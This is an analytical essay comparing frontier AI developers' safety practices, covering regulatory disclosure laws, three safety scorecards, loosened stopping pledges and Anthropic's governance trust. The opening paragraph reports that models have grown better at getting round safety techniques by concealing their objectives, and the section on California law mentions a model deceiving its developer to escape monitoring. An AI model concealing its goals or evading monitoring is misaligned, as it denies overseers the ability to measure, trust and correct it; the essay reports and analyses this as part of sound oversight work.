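A newer problem is that models themselves may make safety tests less reliable. Nolan reports that, according to Anthropic, its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result." If the developer is losing this ability, an outsider with less access probably is too. Good test results would then be weaker evidence with each generation of models, whoever made them.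 Tests can also miss things even when a model isn't concealing anything. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes Anthropic's warning that some abilities may come to light only after people are using a model.

An auditor with internal access can check things that a model's answers don't reveal, such as whether the monitoring system was running in a given month, whether anyone read its alerts, and whether a manager overruled a team that wanted more testing. OpenAI has agreed to give four organisations roughly this kind of access, and Anthropic has promised to embed outside evaluators. Both arrangements are voluntary and very new. As the history of financial auditing shows, a company that picks its own auditor can choose a lenient one, and an auditor that hopes to be invited back has an incentive to go easy on it.

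Decisions against a company's own interest are the hardest to fake because they cost it money. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, and Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. There are few such cases, and it is often unclear how much the company lost. Zvi gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion. If delaying a flagship model for six weeks cost Anthropic a tenth of its sales over that time, it would lose nearly $800 million. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could afford this many times over. But its contracts for computing power run to hundreds of billions of dollars and it can't cancel most of them, so a long pause would be a much more convincing signal than a short one.

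A safety practice can be hard to fake and still not work. A company can sacrifice $800 million for a safeguard that turns out to be ineffective, leaving its models as dangerous as before. The sacrifice is good evidence about the company's motives, but a well-designed test is better evidence about the harm its models might do. A hospital choosing a model should therefore give more weight to the test, while someone predicting how the company will behave in a situation that no test covers should give more weight to the sacrifice.

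### What the law will reveal, and when

Until recently, outsiders knew about a developer's safety practices mostly what it chose to tell them. Several laws are changing this, at different speeds.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about these risks, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. Among the companies covered, publishing a framework now does little to distinguish careful developers from careless ones, because both must do it. The contents of the frameworks should become more informative, since exaggeration is now a legal risk.

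Much of the most interesting material goes only to the state. Large developers have to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. All frontier developers have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. From January 2027 the office must publish a yearly report on incidents, but it has to anonymise and combine the information. The public might learn that there were six incidents but not that five were at the same company, which a comparison would need. The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Its loss-of-control category, for instance, covers only cases in which someone is hurt or killed, although a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without an injury.

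New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The office is due to publish annual reports, which will help readers compare developers only if they name companies.

Illinois's SB 315 adds audits starting in 2028. These could give outsiders evidence they now lack almost completely, but much depends on the standard the auditors use. If they check only whether a developer follows its own framework, a developer that promises little will pass easily, while one that promises a lot may fail despite doing more for safety. Readers would have to consider each audit result alongside what the developer had promised.

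The European Union has the broadest powers. Its AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and ask for source code. It can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The strictest duties apply to the most capable models, including open-weight ones, and cover any developer that offers such a model in Europe, including Chinese and American companies. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

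The Commission has to keep trade secrets confidential, so the public may learn about its findings mainly through fines and recalls. A lack of fines could mean that developers are behaving well or that the Commission is still reviewing the documents. None of the laws now in force requires a developer to tell the public which safety objections its executives overruled, which is probably what outsiders would most like to know.

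### Other explanations for a difference

Even a reliably documented difference between developers may reflect something other than how much they care about safety, such as their size. A large company can run more tests and publish longer system cards than a small one without being more worried about the results. Fixed costs widen the gap, since a $5 million experiment is trivial for Google but a serious expense for Mistral.

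A developer's lead over its rivals is another confounder, since restraint is easier for a company that is far ahead. One way to address this is to watch a single company as its position changes. Zvi thinks Anthropic's models fell behind in the third quarter of 2026 and regained the lead with Claude Opus 5.5. If the company tested less while it was behind, that would support the convergence argument. This comparison holds the company's size, country and customers roughly constant, but not everything, because the attack on Hugging Face in July gave every developer a new reason for caution.

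Home country matters too, since a Chinese developer may report to its regulator what an American one would publish.

Developers also sell different products, so a company whose chatbot is popular with teenagers will have more child-safety failures than one that sells mainly to banks, even if it works harder to prevent them. Anthropic says in its prospectus, according to NDTV Profit, that how well it can verify customers depends on how they get access to its models. Two developers with the same rules could therefore catch different numbers of criminals if their customers get access in different ways. An open-weight developer can't ban anyone who has already downloaded the model, but it chose to release the weights, so this shouldn't excuse it the way size might excuse Mistral.

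Differences in developers' willingness to disclose incidents may distort comparisons most. Suppose one developer has 10 serious incidents in a year, detects 8 and publishes all 8. Another has 20, detects 10 because it monitors less, and publishes 3. The first has half as many incidents, but counting announcements would make it look nearly three times as dangerous. Incidents that outsiders discover are a fairer basis for comparison, though what outsiders find still depends on where they look.

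With only nine developers and at least five confounders, statistics can't separate these influences. The likelihood ratio should therefore use the rate at which a careless developer with the same money, lead, regulators and customers would delay a model, rather than the rate for careless developers in general. For a rich company that is a year ahead, that rate might be 25%, and its six-week delay would then raise the probability that it is careful from 50% to only about 55%. For a company in debt whose rival is about to release a model, the rate might be 1%.

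## What safety scorecards measure and what they show

Three groups of researchers have each tried to examine developers with equal scrutiny by applying the same questions to every company. The Future of Life Institute graded nine developers on most of their safety practices. Stelling and colleagues scored the text of twelve safety frameworks, and a third group checked whether sixteen companies had kept promises they made to the White House. Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places in all three studies. The rankings of the other companies differ much more between studies, and all three studies depend heavily on what companies choose to publish.

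### The AI Safety Index

For its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence under 37 indicators. Each is a specific thing to look for, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its models. The indicators belong to six domains:

- risk assessment (6 indicators): how a company tests its current models, and whether outsiders test them too
- current harms (9): results on public safety benchmarks, privacy, military use and the record of serious incidents
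- safety frameworks (4): the quality of the published policy
- existential safety (4): plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities
- governance and accountability (4): company structure and the treatment of whistleblowers
- information sharing (10): openness about models and incidents, participation in voluntary schemes, and positions on regulation

The institute's staff searched public documents and news reports up to 3 June 2026 and sent every company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, although xAI had answered before.

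Seven outside experts then graded the companies. Six are academics: Stuart Russell (Berkeley), David Krueger (Montreal), Tegan Maharaj (HEC Montréal), Sharon Li (Wisconsin–Madison), Robert Trager (Oxford) and Yi Zeng (Renmin University of China). The seventh, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. The experts graded only the domains they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain grades, so the ten indicators on information sharing count for as much in total as the four on existential safety.

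The grades follow the American scale, on which an A is worth 4 points, a B 3, a C 2, a D 1 and an F 0, with about 0.3 added for a plus or subtracted for a minus.

| Company | Score | Grade | Winter 2025 grade | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
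| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not included | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

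Each company gets the highest letter grade whose value its score reaches, which can make small differences in score look large. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04. One passage of the institute's report gives OpenAI a C+, but the report's table gives it a C, which is consistent with how the institute converted the other scores.

In the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's safety index, Anthropic leads five domains and OpenAI is narrowly ahead on risk assessment. Anthropic led every domain in the previous edition, *AI Safety Index Report* (2025). Meta has risen from sixth place to fourth, while xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh and from a D to an F. Part of xAI's fall may come from changes in how the institute measures safety. The summer edition added indicators for serious incidents and military use, and reviewers criticised xAI over reports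 that people had used Grok to generate sexual images of children. xAI had also stopped answering the survey. Its lower grade therefore doesn't establish that it was taking fewer precautions than six months earlier.

No company did well on existential safety. The reviewers found no explicit strategy even at the three leading companies, which scored higher than the rest mainly because of their past research and support for outside researchers. In the earlier winter edition, no company scored above a D in this domain, and The Independent reported an F for Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, xAI and Z.ai. Press accounts of the summer edition are less reliable. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* describes all nine companies as failing on existential threats, although three of them got a D or D+. It also swaps the ranks of Z.ai, which came fifth, and DeepSeek, which came eighth.

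The grades reflect some concrete differences. Anthropic is the only one of the nine companies that publishes both its system prompts (the standing instructions a model gets before a user types anything) and a specification of how its models should behave. OpenAI publishes only a specification, xAI only some of its prompts, and the other six neither. OpenAI leads on risk assessment because it tests for a wider range of dangers and works with a greater variety of outside testers. But the Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay for some of their outside testing, and one reviewer complained that Anthropic had no independent audit.

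### Marking the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, derived 65 weighted criteria from what industries such as nuclear power and aviation expect of a safety plan. One criterion is whether a framework states the greatest harm the company is willing to accept, even if only by describing a scenario. A framework scores 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 25% if it covers it partially, and 50% if it covers it moderately well. A company that says it "may" do something scores lower than one that says it "will". The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, covering how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them with safeguards, and governs the process.

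Totals range from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33%, G42 (an AI company in Abu Dhabi) 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. The one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means very little. If all the criteria counted equally, raising OpenAI's mark on one from 50% to 75% would add about 0.4 points to its total, so three such changes would probably raise it above Anthropic.

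The gap is wider on governance. Anthropic scored 49%, G42 38%, OpenAI 35%, Microsoft 25%, Amazon 21% and Google DeepMind 12%. Anthropic scored 75% for describing an executive responsible for risk, while most companies scored zero on that criterion. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit.

Low marks were predictable, because the standard comes from industries that have had decades to learn from accidents. Stelling and colleagues therefore also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best mark any company achieved on each criterion. If one company scored 80% and 20% on two criteria and another scored 20% and 60%, their averages would be 50% and 40%, but the ceiling would be 70%.

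The real ceiling is 54%, three times the median. For governance it is 75%, against a median of 20%. These ceilings are probably a little too high, because the best of twelve marks may be one that the researchers set too generously. But that can hardly explain the 55-point gap in governance, and a company doesn't need a scientific breakthrough to appoint a risk officer or commission an audit. The gap is much smaller for analysing risks, where the ceiling is 39% and the median 17%. In this area, even the best companies may not yet know how to do what the criteria require.

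Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. This may be one reason why G42, a less prominent developer, came third, since a framework written with the assessors' advice is likely to fit their criteria.

The study also covers an older version of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, which had the stronger stopping pledge. The institute's reviewers had seen the newer version and criticised its weaker pledge, but still gave Anthropic the best grade for its framework.

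### Promises to the White House

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen companies, and Apple signed up the following year. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence that each company had met them by the end of 2024. They accepted only what the companies had published and ignored leaks and press reports, partly so that each company controlled its own score.

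OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83%. Anthropic met 24, Google 23, Microsoft 22, and Amazon and Meta 20 each. The mean score was 53%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. Many of the lower-scoring companies, such as Palantir and Salesforce, don't train frontier models, so the gap between the highest and lowest scores exaggerates how much frontier developers differ.

Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, with an average of 17%, and eleven scored zero. (Wang and colleagues also give a figure of 22.9%, but only 17% fits the individual scores they report.) Only Anthropic described a programme for detecting insider threats. The companies that scored zero may still protect their weights, and they have good reasons not to describe their defences to potential thieves. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed enough to pass two of the three indicators, so companies don't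 need to keep all their security practices secret.

Even yes-or-no questions required a lot of judgement. Two researchers separately answered all 480 questions and agreed on 363 (76%). About half of the final answers were yes, so random guessing would have produced agreement roughly half the time, and the researchers' result was about midway between chance and perfect agreement. The whole team settled the other 117 answers by discussion. OpenAI leads Anthropic by a single indicator, which is well within this uncertainty.

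Four indicators are about identifying AI-generated images and audio. A company whose models produce neither passes all four without doing anything, which adds 13 percentage points to its score.

Assessments of Meta's record on child safety show how much a rating depends on the question asked. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although they noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues" and cited a $375 million jury finding. Wang and colleagues checked whether Meta had taken any of the steps it promised, while the reviewer judged what had happened to children.

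### What silence does to a score

A careful company that publishes almost nothing would do badly in all three studies. For example, a company that had met 27 of the White House indicators but publicly documented only 12 would score 40%, while one that had met only 15 and documented them all would score 50%.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also had news reports and benchmark results, so they had some information even about secretive companies. But the institute can't verify what companies say about themselves and has to assume that official reports are true, so a dishonest company could score better than one that says nothing.

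The five companies that answered the institute's survey took the top five places in the index. Answering the survey is also one of the ten information-sharing indicators. If the reviewers weighted those ten equally, an A instead of an F on this indicator would add 4 ÷ 10 ÷ 6, or about 0.07 points, to a company's overall score. That is more than enough to explain Z.ai's 0.01-point lead over Alibaba, but it hardly affects the 1.36-point gap between Google DeepMind and xAI.

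The answers can also help a company in other domains, as with Meta's unpublished whistleblowing policy. But Z.ai answered too and still got an F for governance, so answering doesn't guarantee a good grade. Stronger safety work may also make a company more likely to answer, because a company with a large safety team has more to report and more people to report it.

Missing evidence can lower a company's grade as much as unfavorable evidence. The reviewers cited a case of retaliation against a whistleblower at Alibaba and knew of none at Z.ai, yet Alibaba got a D- for governance and Z.ai got an F. Other parts of the governance domain, such as company structure, may explain some of the difference.

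### The indicators and the reviewers

Some of the Future of Life Institute's indicators have little to do with what a company does to prevent harm. A company can gain credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe, and for having leaders who talk publicly about catastrophic risks. On their own these are differences in presentation, although a leader who has warned the public about a danger may find it harder to ignore that danger later. The institute acknowledges that it may undervalue a company's safety culture, because culture is hard to document.

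Several reviewers have strong public views about extreme risks from AI. Krueger started a well-known 2023 statement on the risk of human extinction, and he told the Future of Life Institute that companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans was "scandalous". Russell said companies were planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so." People with these views will tend to grade existential safety harshly. Someone who considers superintelligence a fantasy would probably leave that domain out of the scorecard.

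A harsh panel could lower every company's grade without changing the ranking, but reviewers who favour companies that talk about risk as they do could distort it. Anthropic's executives often speak about catastrophe, while the reviewers faulted Mistral's executives for playing it down. A reviewer who shares Anthropic's fears may read its documents more charitably. Outsiders can't fully check for this bias because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

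There is some evidence that the reviewers looked beyond what companies say about safety. xAI failed, even though Musk has warned about AI for years. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic's military work and its reliance on interpretability, which one reviewer dismissed, arguing that "detection is not prevention." They gave little credit just for having a document. xAI got a D for its published framework, only one step above the D- that Z.ai and Alibaba got without one.

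Future scores may be less informative than this one because the Future of Life Institute advises each company on raising its score "with relatively modest effort", and a careless company could follow that advice too. Publicising a whistleblowing policy, as the institute recommends to Z.ai, would take little effort. But the institute also wants Anthropic to restore its pledge to pause, and that pledge could be very expensive to keep.

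### Chinese developers and Mistral

The institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese law for each domain so that they wouldn't judge Chinese companies only by American disclosure norms. One national standard, for example, sets out how to assess the security of a generative AI service. The standard is formally voluntary, but regulators refer to it when deciding whether a company has met its legal duties, and penalties under the underlying laws can reach 5% of turnover.

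The reviewers gave some credit for following such rules. According to the Future of Life Institute, the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership. Legal compliance should count in full when judging how much a company reduces expected harm, because a filter prevents the same harm whether or not the law requires it. But compliance is a poorer guide to how the company will deal with dangers the law doesn't cover, which in China still include most catastrophic ones.

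Z.ai and Alibaba do best on current harms, the domain that depends least on their own documents. Both got a C-, compared with a D- for Meta and a C for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The other domains may therefore understate how careful Z.ai and Alibaba are. DeepSeek works under the same laws but got a D-, so Chinese regulation can't fully explain their C- grades.

Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the institute's approach doesn't suit the way it develops models, NDTV reports. Mistral lets people download and modify its models. Its complaint is reasonable for some indicators, such as whether a company can stop customers from retraining a model to remove its safeguards. But any company can publish a safety framework, however it distributes its models. Z.ai and Alibaba also release open models, and they scored higher. Tegmark said the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about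 the survey without a response.

### Changing the weights

There is a good case for giving more weight to current harms, one of the institute's six domains. It is the only domain that is mainly about outcomes, and companies have less control over the evidence. It is still an imperfect measure, because reviewers regarded passing the benchmarks as "basic functionality" and a company's incident record depends partly on who uses its products. But it is probably the best available check on whether companies rank highly just for their paperwork.

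Suppose current harms counts for half of the total and the other five domains share the rest equally. The published score already includes current harms at one-sixth, so the new score is

0.6 × published score + 0.4 × current-harms grade

| Company | Published score | Reweighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.68 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.07 |
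| Z.ai | 0.88 | 1.21 |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | 1.20 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.20 |

Meta falls behind Z.ai and Alibaba, and xAI falls behind DeepSeek. These comparisons use the lowest score each letter grade can represent, because the institute doesn't publish exact domain scores. Meta would fall behind both Chinese companies whatever the exact scores were, but xAI might stay ahead of DeepSeek, because an F covers everything from zero to just under 0.7.

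The top three keep their places and their large lead. No choice of weights could put another company above any of them, because each has a higher grade in every domain than any of the other six. Their order is a little less secure, since OpenAI could overtake Anthropic if risk assessment, where it leads, and existential safety, where both have a D+, counted for much more than everything else.

### Which gaps hold up

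Reweighting tests only one of the choices behind a score. A more informative test is whether other researchers using different questions rank the developers in the same order.

| Company | AI Safety Index | Safety frameworks | White House commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 83% |
| Google (DeepMind) | 2.01 | 20% | 77% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 67% |
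| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | not included |
| Microsoft | not included | 18% | 73% |
| Amazon | not included | 18% | 67% |

The order of Anthropic and OpenAI varies between scorecards. Anthropic has a clear lead in the index, but the two are a point apart on frameworks, and OpenAI is slightly ahead on the White House commitments. GuideLight AI Standards tied them in its 2026 grading. A customer choosing between the two would learn little from their overall scores.

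Anthropic's advantage in governance is better supported. The institute's reviewers gave Anthropic a B and OpenAI a C, and Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic 14 points higher. But they scored OpenAI six points higher on identifying risks and seven points higher on analysing them. OpenAI's documents give more detail than Anthropic's on which dangers to look for and how to measure them, but less on who is responsible for safety.

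Google DeepMind's lead over Meta depends on what the researchers assessed. Google DeepMind is far ahead in the index, but Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point ahead. They found that Meta described threats in more detail, while Google DeepMind used phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". They also cite AI Lab Watch, a separate tracker of safety practices, which gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Google DeepMind's advantage seems to come from its research and testing rather than the wording of its framework.

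These comparisons are not fully independent of one another. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to assess frameworks, and AI Lab Watch's records to assess research. All the evaluators also read many of the same company documents, so a misleading system card could raise a developer's score on several scorecards at once.

Even so, the gap between the top three and the rest of the index is large and has lasted. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), only three of the seven companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported substantive tests for abilities that could contribute to large-scale harm such as bioterrorism. The same three led the next two editions. This is good evidence that they do more testing, since their reports contain methods and results, which are harder to invent than a statement of principle. The evidence is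 weaker for Chinese developers and Mistral, because neither of the other two studies includes them.

There is little reason to trust the order of the lower six. Meta's fourth place depends on the weights. Z.ai and Alibaba are so close that one reviewer's grade could have reversed their order. If four reviewers graded a domain and one had given Alibaba a D+ instead of a D, Alibaba's overall score would have risen by 0.3 ÷ 4 ÷ 6, or a little over 0.01 points, enough to pass Z.ai.

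None of these scores measures expected harm, so a company with twice another's score isn't necessarily half as dangerous. The companies at the top of the index also build some of the most capable models, which can do more damage if their safeguards fail.

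## Whether safety pledges and governance structures bind

Companies earn credit on scorecards for promises that they can later rewrite. Axios reports in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index described the leading developers' changes to their stopping pledges as "moving the goalposts". A pledge restrains a company if breaking it would seriously hurt the company, or if someone outside management can enforce it. Rewriting a policy does a company very little harm, and at most developers nobody can stop management from doing it.

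### How the stopping pledges changed

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each began with a fairly plain promise to stop under some conditions, and each has since loosened it.

| Developer | First promise | What replaced it | How rivals' conduct counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: pause training if safeguards fall behind the models' abilities | February 2026: delay only in limited circumstances | Anthropic promises to delay only while it has a significant lead |
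| OpenAI | December 2023: release nothing above "medium" risk after safeguards, and stop developing anything at "critical" | April 2025: put safeguards in place before release at "high" capability, and during development too at "critical" | OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: put release or development on hold, or add other protections, if safeguards aren't ready | February 2025: a hold becomes one possible response. The Future of Life Institute now counts the pledge as dropped | Google DeepMind's use of some safeguards may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones |
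| Meta | February 2025: stop development if a model poses a "critical" risk that Meta can't reduce | By July 2026, the institute counts the pledge as dropped | The 2025 thresholds covered only harm that Meta's model would "uniquely" make possible |

All four companies have made their safeguards depend partly on what their rivals do. Meta's condition is the easiest to overlook. Its promise to stop applies only if its model would uniquely enable a harm. If a competitor's model could already guide someone through making a pathogen, the promise could cease to cover an equally capable Meta model, even with its wording unchanged.

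#### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

According to Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, Anthropic originally made a simple promise to stop building its models if it thought their abilities had outstripped its ability to control them. The 2023 policy made an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

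Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024. It said it might lower its safeguards if any other developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own models would then add little to the risk. It promised that if it did so, it would also admit how dangerous the situation was and press the American government to regulate. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, went much further by releasing Anthropic from its promise if a rival is close behind, even if that rival has done nothing reckless.

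Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and many of the strictest safeguards for future models are now recommendations. Anthropic also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets nonbinding safety goals that the company reports its progress on. Its new Risk Reports, due every three to six months, describe the dangers its models pose and how well its safeguards address them, and outside experts review some of these reports.

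Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite: its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slower to act than it had hoped, and one company couldn't achieve some of the security it had promised for later models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, added that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone if it stopped training models while its competitors carried on.

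Outsiders will probably learn more from the Risk Reports than from the old system, which mostly showed a model's level of safeguards, but publishing a risk doesn't reduce it. Suppose Anthropic's filters have to block 99% of requests for help with a pathogen but block only 80%. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic was supposed to withhold the model. Now Anthropic can report the 80% figure and release the model anyway if OpenAI is close behind.

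The condition about a lead also means that the promise applies mainly when stopping would do little harm to Anthropic's competitive position. If Anthropic is two months ahead and needs six months to fix its safeguards, stopping would leave it four months behind, so it would have good reason to decide that its lead isn't significant. If OpenAI had the same rule, it wouldn't stop either, because it isn't in the lead. Both companies might prefer a joint pause, but they could both continue without breaking a promise.

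Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since made a promise that sounds much stronger. When the company's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, he said that it would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and wouldn't bend to business or political pressure, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). He didn't mention rivals, but Zvi reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. Investors may be able to sue over a knowingly false speech, but they can sue more easily over a prospectus, which is where Anthropic put the weaker promise.

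#### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI allows itself to lower its requirements after a rival's release only if it meets four conditions. It must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The condition about overall risk matters most. If the rival's model is as capable as OpenAI's and anyone can download it, criminals will use that one, and weaker filters at OpenAI will do little extra damage. If the rival's model is much less capable, weaker filters at OpenAI could give criminals help they can't get elsewhere. The condition about being more protective than the rival wouldn't prevent this. If OpenAI's filters block 90% of dangerous requests and the rival's block 50%, OpenAI could drop to 60% and still meet that condition. Another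 developer with a similar clause could then use OpenAI's 60% to justify weakening its own filters.

OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met the conditions. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that Altman, or someone he designates, can overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group on whether a model is safe enough to release. The group therefore can't prevent a bad decision, though it can make one embarrassing, particularly if its advice becomes public.

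### What became of other promises

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of its computing power to controlling superintelligence, gave itself four years to do so, and set up a team called Superalignment to lead the work. The team never received that share, and OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 after both of its leaders resigned. When American senators asked about the promise that summer, OpenAI replied that it had always meant the computing power for safety work across the company rather than for a single team.

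OpenAI is partly right, because its announcement said it expected many teams to contribute. But the announcement was about superintelligence, while OpenAI's letter to the senators was about "AI safety", which could include stopping today's chatbots from insulting people. Suppose the promise comes to 20 units of computing power, and OpenAI was going to use 15 on ordinary safety work anyway. If that work counts toward the promise, OpenAI has to add only 5 more. The four years aren't over, so OpenAI could still keep the promise literally, but outsiders can't check without figures for how it uses its computing power.

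OpenAI kept another promise late. In its first framework, it committed to publishing a scorecard that rated each category of risk separately. When it released GPT-4o in May 2024, it said only that the model rated no higher than "medium" in any category. It published the separate ratings in August.

Google promised the White House that it would publish a safety report with each significant new model, but it published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro several weeks after making the model available in March 2025. Google said that the first release was experimental, but that label does not reduce the damage a model can do. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking a similar promise it had made in Seoul. In February 2025, Google also removed a 2018 commitment not to build AI for weapons from its published principles, arguing that democracies should lead in AI at a time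 of global competition. Other developers have moved the same way. Tegmark told Axios that companies that once broadly prohibited military work had changed a great deal.

Meta broke a promise to release its models openly, and doing so may have made people safer. Zuckerberg stated the commitment in July 2024, when he argued that open weights were good for safety. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly, and in April 2026 the company did not release the weights of its new flagship model, Muse Spark. People who think open weights let criminals remove safeguards have reason to welcome this, but it makes Meta's next promise harder to believe.

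xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and said it would finish it within three months. It missed the deadline and published the final version in August, by which time it had already released Grok 4. Unlike Anthropic's disputed edits, this didn't involve any difficult question about rivals or thresholds. xAI just had to finish a document.

### The list of complaints against Anthropic

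Critics have put together a much longer list of broken promises for Anthropic than anyone has for these companies. The best-documented complaints are about the company's own policy:

- In October 2023, Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause. It later removed this and didn't mention the removal in its list of changes.
- It had also promised to define the tests for each new level of danger before training models at the level below. It dropped this in October 2024 and acknowledged it only with a later version, which listed the removal as a new change.
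- In May 2025, a week before it released the first model that needed its stricter security standard, Anthropic narrowed that standard. It no longer had to protect the weights from theft by employees with access to the systems that handle them.

Other complaints concern what Anthropic's leaders told people. Two early investors came away from conversations with Dario Amodei believing that Anthropic wouldn't advance the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said did advance the frontier. Some employees replied that holding back had been a strategy at the time and never a formal commitment. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without a record of the conversations.

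Anthropic also had some departing employees sign agreements that forbade them to criticise the company or reveal the agreements' existence. It gave these up in July 2024, after one of its critics made them public. A co-founder said some of the agreements had been unclear about whether people could disclose them, but a former employee said his had been explicit. The critics also object to Anthropic's lobbying and say it has not specified what evidence would make it stop.

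Some readers objected that the list is one-sided, mixes documented facts with guesses about motives, and seems designed to lower trust in Anthropic rather than to work out how the company makes decisions. They argued that leaders sometimes have good reasons to change their minds, and have so many commitments that even an honest leader will fail to keep a few. They also thought that calling a company untrustworthy means little without saying whether it is being compared with other AI developers, ordinary businesses or some ideal.

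The objection is strongest against the private conversations and weakest against the policy edits. Anthropic deleted written promises, which is reason to expect that it may do so again, whatever its motives. But the list is poor evidence that Anthropic is worse than its rivals. OpenAI's departure agreements also banned criticism, and former employees who refused to sign risked losing their shares. Even the critics who drew up the list say that other developers behaved worse over regulation.

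### Anthropic's trust before the share offering

Anthropic's main check on itself is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic says in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted its directors to have the right incentives to balance profit against the public interest when a decision could affect people far beyond the company.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, that originally let it elect one of the company's five directors, then two, and eventually three. It was also entitled to advance notice of certain major board decisions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

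Under a timetable quoted in a discussion of *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, the trust was to elect three of the five directors by November 2024. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston notes that directors appointed by the trust became a majority only on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan joined the board. The trust therefore lacked its planned majority for almost a year and a half after the timetable's date.

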